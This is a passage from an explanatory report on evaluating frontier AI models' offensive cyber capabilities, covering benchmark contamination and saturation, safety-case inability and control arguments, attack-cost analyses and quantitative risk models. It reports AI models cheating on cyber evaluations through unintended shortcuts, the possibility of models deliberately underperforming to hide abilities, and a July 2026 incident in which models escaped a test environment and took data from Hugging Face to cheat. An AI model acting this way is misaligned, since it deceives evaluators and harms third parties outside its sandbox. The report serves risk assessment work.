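Besides planting a weakness, test designers sometimes tell the model what the weakness is or give it some initial access to the system. Even telling the model whether its answer is right can help. This feedback is often realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can see whether he has gained access. It is less realistic for the search for a hidden flaw, because an attacker may not know whether he is looking in the right place.

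Models sometimes find a shortcut that the evaluator didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators don't read the records of each run, they may count a shortcut as a successful attack. But some shortcuts are signs of skill, since a real intruder doesn't have to take the intended route.

*Contamination* is harder to spot. An LLM's training data may include published solutions to old contest challenges or reports on known flaws, and a model trained on a solution can pass the test from memory. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark* tried to prevent this by using 15 original challenges, whereas other benchmarks reuse public contests. This protection gradually disappears after publication, because the new challenges can end up in later training data too.

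Private tests avoid the problem of memorized solutions for longer. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular reports a significant improvement on complex private challenges that models had almost never solved before. Memory of published solutions can't explain that improvement, so at least some of the progress on public benchmarks is probably real.

A model can score much lower on recent vulnerabilities than on older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the recent ones may have been harder, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. The 39% is still a better guide than the 100% to how the model would do against newly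 discovered flaws.

### When models pass everything

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still show that a model has a certain ability, but it can no longer measure the limits of that ability.

AISI ran into this problem with its narrow suite in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. To calculate a horizon, evaluators need to see the model begin to fail as tasks get longer. With too few failures, the data barely constrain the upper end of the estimate. AISI said that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. It could still calculate them by limiting the models' tokens, but the results would then reflect less than the models'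 full ability.

Saturation also makes it hard to measure how fast models are improving. A harder test has no earlier scores, and running old models on it helps only if some of them succeed. On Zero Energy, one model failed every time and two succeeded every time, so the success rates show a jump but not its size. AISI says it can't tell precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

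Models that always succeed can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. An attacker who could already break into such a network would be able to run more attacks on the same budget, which is throughput uplift. The difference is much weaker evidence about whether the newer model can break into targets that the older one could not.

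Replacing a saturated test is slow. Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it on its first use. Rebuilding a benchmark from recent flaws is quicker, and ExploitBench shows that this can again leave models room to improve. Adding active defenders would make ranges harder and more realistic, and AISI said in May that it was working on this. Until such tests exist, the strongest models will keep getting perfect scores on undefended networks, and evaluators will have to infer from those scores how the models would perform on defended ones.

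## How does a test score become a claim about what a misuser could do?

A developer may know that its new model solves 30 of 50 hacking challenges without knowing whether a student could use it to shut down a water plant, or whether a criminal gang would find it worth the trouble. To answer those questions, the developer needs an argument about a particular attacker, a particular victim and the help the model would give. Developers have often left this argument unstated, but researchers have since written it out step by step, which makes the weak steps easier to find.

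### Arguing that a model is unable to help

The simplest reason to think a model is safe is that it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this *inability argument* into a safety case template that a developer could fill in for a real model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways.

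The argument concerns the model without its safeguards. If a model couldn't help an attacker even by answering every request, the developer wouldn't have to show that its refusals work.

The template's top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too broad to test directly, so Goemans and colleagues divide it into one about conventional attacks, whose techniques security experts have seen and understand, and one about novel attacks, which use methods nobody yet knows. Evaluators can't test a model on unknown methods, so the developer instead commits to watching for novel attacks after release, revising the safety case if one appears and, in an emergency, taking the model offline.

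In this template, the developer writes *risk models* for conventional attacks. Each one combines a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. The worked example is a "technical non-expert" who uses the LLM to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst or an engineer, with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, and has several weeks and up to $1,000 to spend. The next level up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same time and money but one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the LLM cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

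There are far too many combinations of attacker, harm and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those in which the least sophisticated abilities could cause serious harm. They reason that if a model can't help even in these cases, it is unlikely to be a great concern in others.

Next the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, safe tasks on which a model's performance should track its performance in the real attack. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Each set has a threshold based on what an apprentice can do. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search. Ideally they test some people from each group, but otherwise they ask experts to estimate the scores.

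Finally, the evaluators run the model. In the example, it attempts the challenges as an agent while a person watches and can give it extra prompts or adjust its tools. Suppose that apprentices solve 40% of the discovery tasks and the model, even with this help, solves 25%, and that it also does worse than apprentices on the exploitation tasks. Working backwards through the template, the evaluators can conclude that the model cannot make a non-expert as good as an apprentice at the real attack, because it is worse than an apprentice at the tasks. This risk model is then no cause for concern. If the same holds for every other risk model on the list, they can conclude that the model gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks.

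Each step depends on an assumption. Goemans and colleagues state most of these assumptions, along with *defeaters*, which are considerations that would undermine a step if true.

| Step | Assumption | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| From overall cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | The developer will notice a novel attack and respond in time | Harm may come faster than the response; withdrawing a model is against the developer's commercial interest |
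| From conventional attacks to risk models | The list includes the easiest dangerous scenarios | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| From risk models to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks would be no help in the real attack | Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly at; a combined score may hide an ability |
| From proxy tasks to a test result | The evaluators brought out as much ability as the attacker could | Attackers may have better tools or private data; a model might deliberately underperform |

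### How much doubt the argument can bear

The threshold is harder to set than the example suggests. Goemans and colleagues define both the non-expert and the apprentice as people with access to commercial AI models, yet they want evaluators to measure what these people can do with an internet search alone. An apprentice who already uses last year's model would probably score higher than one limited to search, so a developer that based the threshold on the higher score would find it easier to keep a new model below it.

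Goemans and colleagues also define uplift narrowly, counting only help that moves an attacker up to a higher level, so their definition leaves out throughput uplift. They acknowledge that a better framework would include larger and more frequent attacks, as well as AI systems that act on their own. The omission looks more serious now than it did in 2024, because the best evidence in the records of attacks from 2025 and 2026 is on these points.

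The easiest risk models are a good place to start testing, but an LLM's failure to help in those cases is a poor reason to stop. LLMs' abilities are too uneven to assume that they always help beginners before they help experts. An LLM may be unable to guide a beginner through a whole attack but still save an expert months on one difficult stage, which may be all the help the expert needs.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of the template with seven components, all of which had to hold for its conclusion to follow. If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each:

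P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer could do better by supporting one claim with several lines of evidence, so that the claim still has support if one fails.

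Some of the components are far below 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expanded the part of the template on novel attacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. They think doubt about this claim is quite likely justified, because attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. Another step is to infer that no AI-enabled novel attack will cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, on the grounds that no past novel attack did. But the reason for treating novel attacks separately was that they might not resemble past ones.

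Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely eight of the defeaters were to hold. They used 50 simulated experts, which were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different professional roles. The panel rated seven of the defeaters 62% to 73% likely. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to hide its abilities and get past fine-tuning (further training that evaluators use to bring those abilities out). The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise. They count this as an advantage, but it is a limited one because 50 copies of a small model can easily agree and all be wrong. The high ratings apply to the template as it stood, and Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove or reduce most of the doubts with more work.

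Barrett and colleagues' practical advice may be more useful than their percentages. A developer that writes a safety case for a product it wants to sell has a motive to find the product safe. It might unintentionally choose unusually hard proxy tasks, or use "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top of the argument than at the bottom. The researchers therefore want people inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws in the case. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

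### Google DeepMind's analysis of attackers' costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with attacks instead of a claim about safety. They were dissatisfied with tests that gave defenders nothing to act on. For example, if a model does well at working out how a compiled program functions, a company still doesn't know which defences to strengthen.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because some stages take months of expert work, which only well-funded groups can afford. If AI makes those stages cheap, more groups can attempt such attacks, and the groups that already could may attempt more of them. They therefore want to measure how far a model reduces the cost of an attack, which they do in four steps.

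They start by choosing which attacks to study. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving more than 20 countries. Many of the listed uses were mundane, such as reading up on published vulnerabilities or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The researchers combined these records with accounts of real break-ins from Google's security business Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They then selected seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

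- phishing
- malware, or malicious software, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses the way a website queries its database
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

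Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Researchers could price the same attacks again as models improve and see how quickly AI was making them cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the bottlenecks in each type of attack. Besides analysing Mandiant's data, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to reproduce each stage without AI, and what else the stage would cost. The team converted the days into money and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

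Weaponization, or preparing the means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. A single case could change the averages a lot. Including SolarWinds raised the average cost of the last stage, in which the intruder achieves the actual goal, from $16,500 to $525,000.

A stage's share of an attack's cost limits how much a model can save the attacker by making that stage cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $40,000 for weaponization and $5,000 for delivery. A model that halves the cost of weaponization saves the attacker 20% of the total, while halving the cost of delivery saves 2.5%.

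But a step that takes an expert only an hour, and so counts for almost nothing in this analysis, might be impossible for a beginner. Rodriguez and colleagues asked how much effort each stage would take a Google expert, so the bottlenecks they found are probably a better guide to what holds back skilled groups than to what holds back novices.

For the third stage, the team chose 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs to test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. In the final stage, they run the model and combine the results into a "cost differential score". They suggest basing the score on how long the model takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.

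Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. In the latest version of the paper, these were both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The model's success rate was highest in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, at 40%. It was 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of the same failed approach. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

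That result dates from early 2025 and is now out of date. Even then it was weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge. Later tests by AISI and others showed how much a larger budget can raise a score, so a patient attacker may have been able to get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

The 2025 paper also didn't complete the last step of its method. It reports solve rates and charts where costs might fall, but doesn't estimate how much cheaper an attack would become. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of developing malware by 30%. The attacker has to check the model's work and finish what it couldn't do, which might take almost as long as working without it. But the reduction could also be much larger than 30% if the model can do the one part the attacker could never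 have managed alone.

The method is most convincing as a way to choose what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and did too little to test reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access once inside. A defender can use that finding even without a reliable figure for costs.

### Whether attackers would use the ability

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object to treating capability tests as measures of risk. They compare the field's interest in hacking benchmarks with an earlier fashion in machine learning. In 2013, researchers showed that tiny, carefully calculated changes to an image could make a neural network misidentify it. The 2013 paper has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases in which anyone had used such changes to cause real harm. People who want to fool a camera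 tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

Their framework therefore adds the factors that affect how readily attackers adopt a tool and how much damage follows.

To try out the framework, Lukošiūtė and Swanda studied people who ask a chatbot for help during an attack. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and sent them to three leading models of 2024. A program checked the answers, partly by looking for expected words and partly by running the code.

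| Model | Requests it tried to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Many of the requests also had innocent uses. For example, someone might want to permanently erase a disk to protect their privacy or to destroy evidence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals could not prevent this kind of misuse without also blocking many honest users.

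Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that their test was small. None of the requests concerned getting into a network or moving from one machine to another, and the grading program may have marked some good answers wrong. The test also had no comparison with a search engine, although they recommend that other researchers include one.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, although the models answered almost everything and two of them were right about half the time. They thought a chatbot sped up learning and routine work but didn't let anyone attack on a much larger scale, and that it was of little use to people without technical knowledge.

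That judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of 2024, and RAND's later trial with volunteers fits it fairly well. It doesn't carry over to agents. Most of the factors now look different:

| Factor | Lukošiūtė and Swanda on chatbots | Evidence on agents by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No significant reduction | RAND's agent solved every practice challenge for under $20 in total |
| Scale | Modest gains in speed | A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used an agent against about 30 organisations |
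| Ease of use | Faster learning, but no complete attacks by novices | Ready-made programs let a model run an attack with little guidance |
| Avoiding detection | No change | The NCSC calls current agents "noisy" and easy to detect |
| Who adopts it | A broad range, including advanced state-backed groups | Criminals and state-backed groups both use agents |
| New kinds of attack | Mostly faster versions of known techniques | The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses |
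| More attackers | Little effect | Unclear |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda foresaw much of this, so the factors they listed have held up better than their verdict. They wrote that the risk would rise considerably if someone released open-source tools that automated parts of an attack, and that agents might spread once building them no longer took great skill.

The framework has no rule for combining the factors, and new evidence can't fix that. Two assessors could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the overall risk was moderate or high. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also judged the factors rather than measuring them.

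Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely to get early warning of changes. They accept that their list is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Experience with agents partly supports the objection. Evaluators who tested autonomous hacking in 2024 were measuring something that few attackers could yet use, and their results turned out to be a useful warning. But people who read those results as a measure of the danger at the time were wrong, which was Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main complaint.

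*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar position with a different picture, in which an attacker climbs a ladder towards a gate. Beyond the gate, some harmful outcome becomes feasible. The attacker's money, skills and access to systems are rungs he already has, and a model can add some of the missing ones. The same model may bring a state agency to the gate and leave a novice far below it. The picture is helpful because evaluators have to specify the attacker to use it, but it leaves out whether he would choose an easier route.

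### Why failed and passed tests support different conclusions

The inability argument assumes that any model that could enable the attack would pass the test. If so, a model that fails could not enable the attack. But a pass doesn't show whether the model could, because the assumption allows harmless models to pass too. For example, a model might solve every practice challenge but be no use against a company whose staff are watching the network.

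In practice the premise is never certain, so the difference is one of degree. Suppose an evaluator thinks at first that a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, where "dangerous" means that it would enable a certain attack. The evaluator could use an easy test of one skill or a hard test of a whole attack. With invented pass rates, the results might look like this:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
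|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 95% | 60% |
| Harmless models that pass | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 11% | 31% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 61% | 86% |

These chances come from Bayes' rule. On the easy test, for example, 5% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones fail, so the chance that a failing model is dangerous is 5 / (5 + 40), or 11%.

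A failure on the easy test is reassuring because nearly every dangerous model would have passed, but a pass barely changes the evaluator's mind. A pass on the hard test is much more worrying. A failure there is less reassuring than on the easy test, because some dangerous models can't complete an attack alone but could help a person complete one.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a decision that depended on both kinds of test. Google based its cyber evaluations on the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded, and it counted two that the model solved by an unintended shortcut. Both choices were cautious because they made the model look more capable.

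By then the original challenges could no longer support a claim that a model was incapable. Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder ones, which simulate attacks from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not Google's "critical capability level", at which a model provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reached the same conclusion about that model.

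The score of zero out of 13 is evidence, but it doesn't quite answer Google's question of how far the model reduces an attacker's costs. Google says that automating even part of the key skills could reduce those costs. A model that completed four of the five stages of an attack would save the attacker a lot of work and still score zero. Google has published no partial scores for these challenges. Its security experts made the final decision and may have considered partial progress, but outsiders can't check.

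Even when a test is realistic, we cannot infer the size of the harm from a pass. The 86% in the table is only the chance that the attack becomes possible, regardless of how often it would happen or what it would cost. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats its capability measures as complementary evidence, not as an estimate of how likely real incidents are.

### When models pass most tests

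An inability argument depends on a model failing certain tests, and the best models of late 2026 pass most of them. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run, and RAND found that a widely available agent could solve challenges that nearly all its volunteers had failed. The developer of such a model would find it very hard to defend Goemans and colleagues' example claim, that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

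Nobody has shown that a data analyst with an AI agent could break into a well-run power company, but a developer can't rule it out by pointing to a low test score.

An accident in July 2026 made it harder to dismiss a passed test on the grounds that its targets were artificial. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability, got into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Their ability therefore carried over to at least one real company that had not agreed to be a target. The incident did not measure uplift, because no human attacker was involved, and one company's systems can't represent all the others. But it is evidence against assuming that a model that succeeds on a practice network will fail outside it.

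A developer in this position could look for tests that its model still fails, such as the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set, which GPT-6 Astra could not solve. Such failures support narrower claims, for instance that the model cannot defeat certain very well-protected targets by itself. They don't support claims about easier targets or about what a skilled person could do with the model. The reasoning about the easiest risk models also no longer applies, because failure at easy attacks was a reason to expect failure at hard ones, and that inference doesn't work in reverse.

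Developers can also argue that a model's safeguards prevent harm even though the model has the ability to cause it, which Goemans and colleagues call a *control* argument. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model was the first of the company's Instant models to be treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, with safeguards to match. A developer that makes this argument has to show that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, rather than that the model would fail. A capability test run with the safeguards switched off can't provide that evidence.

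A control argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because people who run them on their own machines can remove the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released model offline, since others can copy and redistribute it. The emergency plan for novel attacks would therefore fail too. For these models, a developer that can no longer claim inability has to argue that the remaining harm would be small or that the benefits justify it.

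Any argument from test scores to misuse needs an estimate of the harm itself. Murray and colleagues try to estimate it with a numerical model that uses scores on one benchmark to predict how often attackers would attempt attacks and scores on another to predict how much damage they would do. An LLM passing more of the existing tests won't supply the information this estimate still lacks, which is about attackers, victims and defenders rather than the LLM.

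## Can the likely harm be put into numbers?

To turn a test score into a sum of money, someone has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and what each success would cost. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, in a project led by SaferAI, made these estimates for nine kinds of attack. In 2026, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied only computer worms, but in much more depth. Both teams warn that their figures are very uncertain.

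### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes SaferAI's six-step method in general terms. The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios and split each one into quantities they can estimate. They estimate those quantities assuming attackers make little or no use of AI. Then they pick test scores that could indicate how useful a model is to attackers, ask experts how the quantities would change at each score, and combine the answers into an expected loss.

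The loss in each scenario is the product of four quantities:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is a product too. An attacker has to get through several of the stages in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so experts estimate the chance of passing each stage given that he has passed the one before:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

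The formula treats every stage as either a success or a failure, so it omits cases where an intruder gets through one stage but leaves traces that make a later stage harder.

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues included two pairs that differ mainly in the size of the victim, to see whether AI lets attackers go after larger and better-defended targets. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help, so finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine would be weak evidence that it does so across cybercrime as a whole.

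### Ransomware against small companies

The team worked through one scenario with human experts. In it, a criminal group at level OC3 of RAND's scale breaks into a small company, locks its data, steals a copy and demands payment. The baseline figures came from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed them.

The team used two benchmarks to account for the model's abilities. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected five, so that a score could represent the hardest task a model can complete. For the best AI of October 2025, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and OpenAI's Codex agent's score of 12.5% on BountyBench. They matched each score to one task on the list.

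The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could complete a given task, then estimated each quantity in the scenario. With ten quantities and five tasks, each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop and then answered again, in a version of a *Delphi study*.

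A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times. This technique, a *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a spread of possible annual losses instead of one figure.

With the human estimates, the expected loss rose with each harder task the imagined model could complete. The expected loss is an average, and a few very large losses pulled it above three-quarters of the simulated losses, so it is considerably worse than a typical outcome in this scenario.

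### Human and simulated experts

The experts took weeks or months to make fifty estimates, each made twice. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. They also used these simulated experts for the small-company scenario, which allowed a direct comparison with the human panel.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of passing each stage were close to the human experts', differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together makes these gaps much larger. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 97% lower. In the final results, the increase in total risk based on the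 human estimates was in places more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one. This was inconsistent with their instructions, which said that the imagined model could also complete all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM's assessment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking, or that the subject of each task may have skewed its estimates.

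The human experts' estimates can't be treated as the correct answers, though. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it. Another gave the same number for all five tasks. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were very confident despite being far from their colleagues. They may have been right, since nobody knows the true values.

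Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, so the experts had to infer how well a model deceives people from how well it solves technical puzzles. Their estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the five tasks the team chose from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

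### What the nine models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who try more often need more infrastructure and face a greater risk of arrest.

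Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase at the 2025 level. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's skill at writing personalised emails and researching the recipients. Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticised this kind of inference, arguing that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck.

In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how the LLM filled in its ranges. Some baseline estimates had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

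Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. But the simulated experts' narrow ranges also distort comparisons. Ranking the nine scenarios by these results would put state espionage near the bottom, partly because of this distortion.

The models also leave out any response by defenders and assume that attackers can get past an LLM's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates. But the method can't estimate the harm from a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out, because there is no baseline to multiply. The estimates are also weak for rare disasters, because experts find it hard to judge their likelihood or potential size.

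### Why the worm study looked at one ability

Halstead and Righetti (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* by asking a narrower question about *worms*, malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The paper covers worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think that slightly different versions could have cost around $100 billion.

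An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that gives an attacker extensive control over widely used systems without their users doing anything. They judge that developing an elite exploit is the bottleneck in building a worm because it is much harder than all the other work combined.

Much of Halstead and Righetti's evidence comes from a leak in April 2017, when hackers published exploits they had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within about ten weeks, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. These are the only two worms after 2008 in the data set of major worms used in their paper. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this too difficult for them.

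Prices also suggest that most professional hackers who work alone cannot make elite exploits. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, and intelligence agencies are among the eventual buyers. If the many thousands of hackers who work alone could make such exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

The leak also provides some evidence against treating exploits as the bottleneck. For a while the stolen exploits were free to everyone, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang released a worm as damaging as WannaCry. Even WannaCry, which state hackers wrote, contained many errors. The rest of the work must therefore take considerable skill too. Russia or North Korea may also have already had exploits of this quality and been saving them for espionage. In that case, the leak saved them resources but did not make an attack any more feasible.

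Halstead and Righetti acknowledge these points. They expect a model that can develop elite exploits to be good at the remaining tasks too, since both depend on general coding skill. Some of their reviewers suggested that worms could do comparable harm without elite exploits. If so, a developer that tested only for the ability to develop elite exploits might learn of the danger too late.

### Ability, willingness and damage

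Unlike SaferAI, which began with benchmark scores, Halstead and Righetti began with the imagined result of a study of people using AI. In that study, access to leading models lets 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They also assume that the models are open-weight and have no safeguards. They therefore don't have to guess what a benchmark score means for a human attacker, but a developer with only benchmark scores still has to work out whether its model would give attackers that much help.

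The calculation divides attackers into five classes based on RAND's scale. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that an attacker is able to launch such a worm by the chance that someone in the class would be willing to:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The chance of at least one attack in a year is one minus the chance that every class refrains:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

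Multiplying the probability of a major attack in a given year by the damage it would cause gives the expected annual loss. In Halstead and Righetti's example, a 20% chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. They count only the first major attack because they could not model how it might lead companies to improve their security or inspire imitators.

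The estimates of ability and willingness, which assume no further progress in AI, show why the imagined study result would matter so much. Each cell gives Halstead and Righetti's figure, then the median expert's, then the median forecaster's.

| Class of attacker | Chance that one attacker can develop elite exploits in a year | Chance that at least one would launch a worm if able |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
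| Individual professional | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of ten | 6%, 1%, 25% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| Team of 100 at state level | 33%, 27%, 70% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| Team of 1,000 at state level | 95%, 94%, 95% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

The attackers most willing to carry out such an attack lack the ability, which is held mostly by attackers who are unwilling to use it. AI that gave this ability to individual professionals would be giving it to people who are not deterred by diplomatic trouble or by damage to their own country's companies.

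The calculation handles the size of each class awkwardly because it assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, while the imagined study gives the ability to only a quarter of one class. The survey's respondents put the number of individual professionals at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. Even if very few of them wanted to release a worm, the chance that at least one did could be high. Multiplying 25% by the willingness of the whole class would miss this. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, they might have done better to include the number of attackers separately.

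### Who answered the survey

The experts and forecasters in the table took part in a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. The forecasters were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in tournaments for predicting world events. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had responses from 13 superforecasters and eight experts, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had responses from 13 superforecasters and four experts.

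The figures for ability and willingness come from the second wave, so "the median expert" in the table is the median of four people's answers. Replacing one of them could have changed it a lot. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Unlike SaferAI's panel, the respondents had no chance to discuss their answers.

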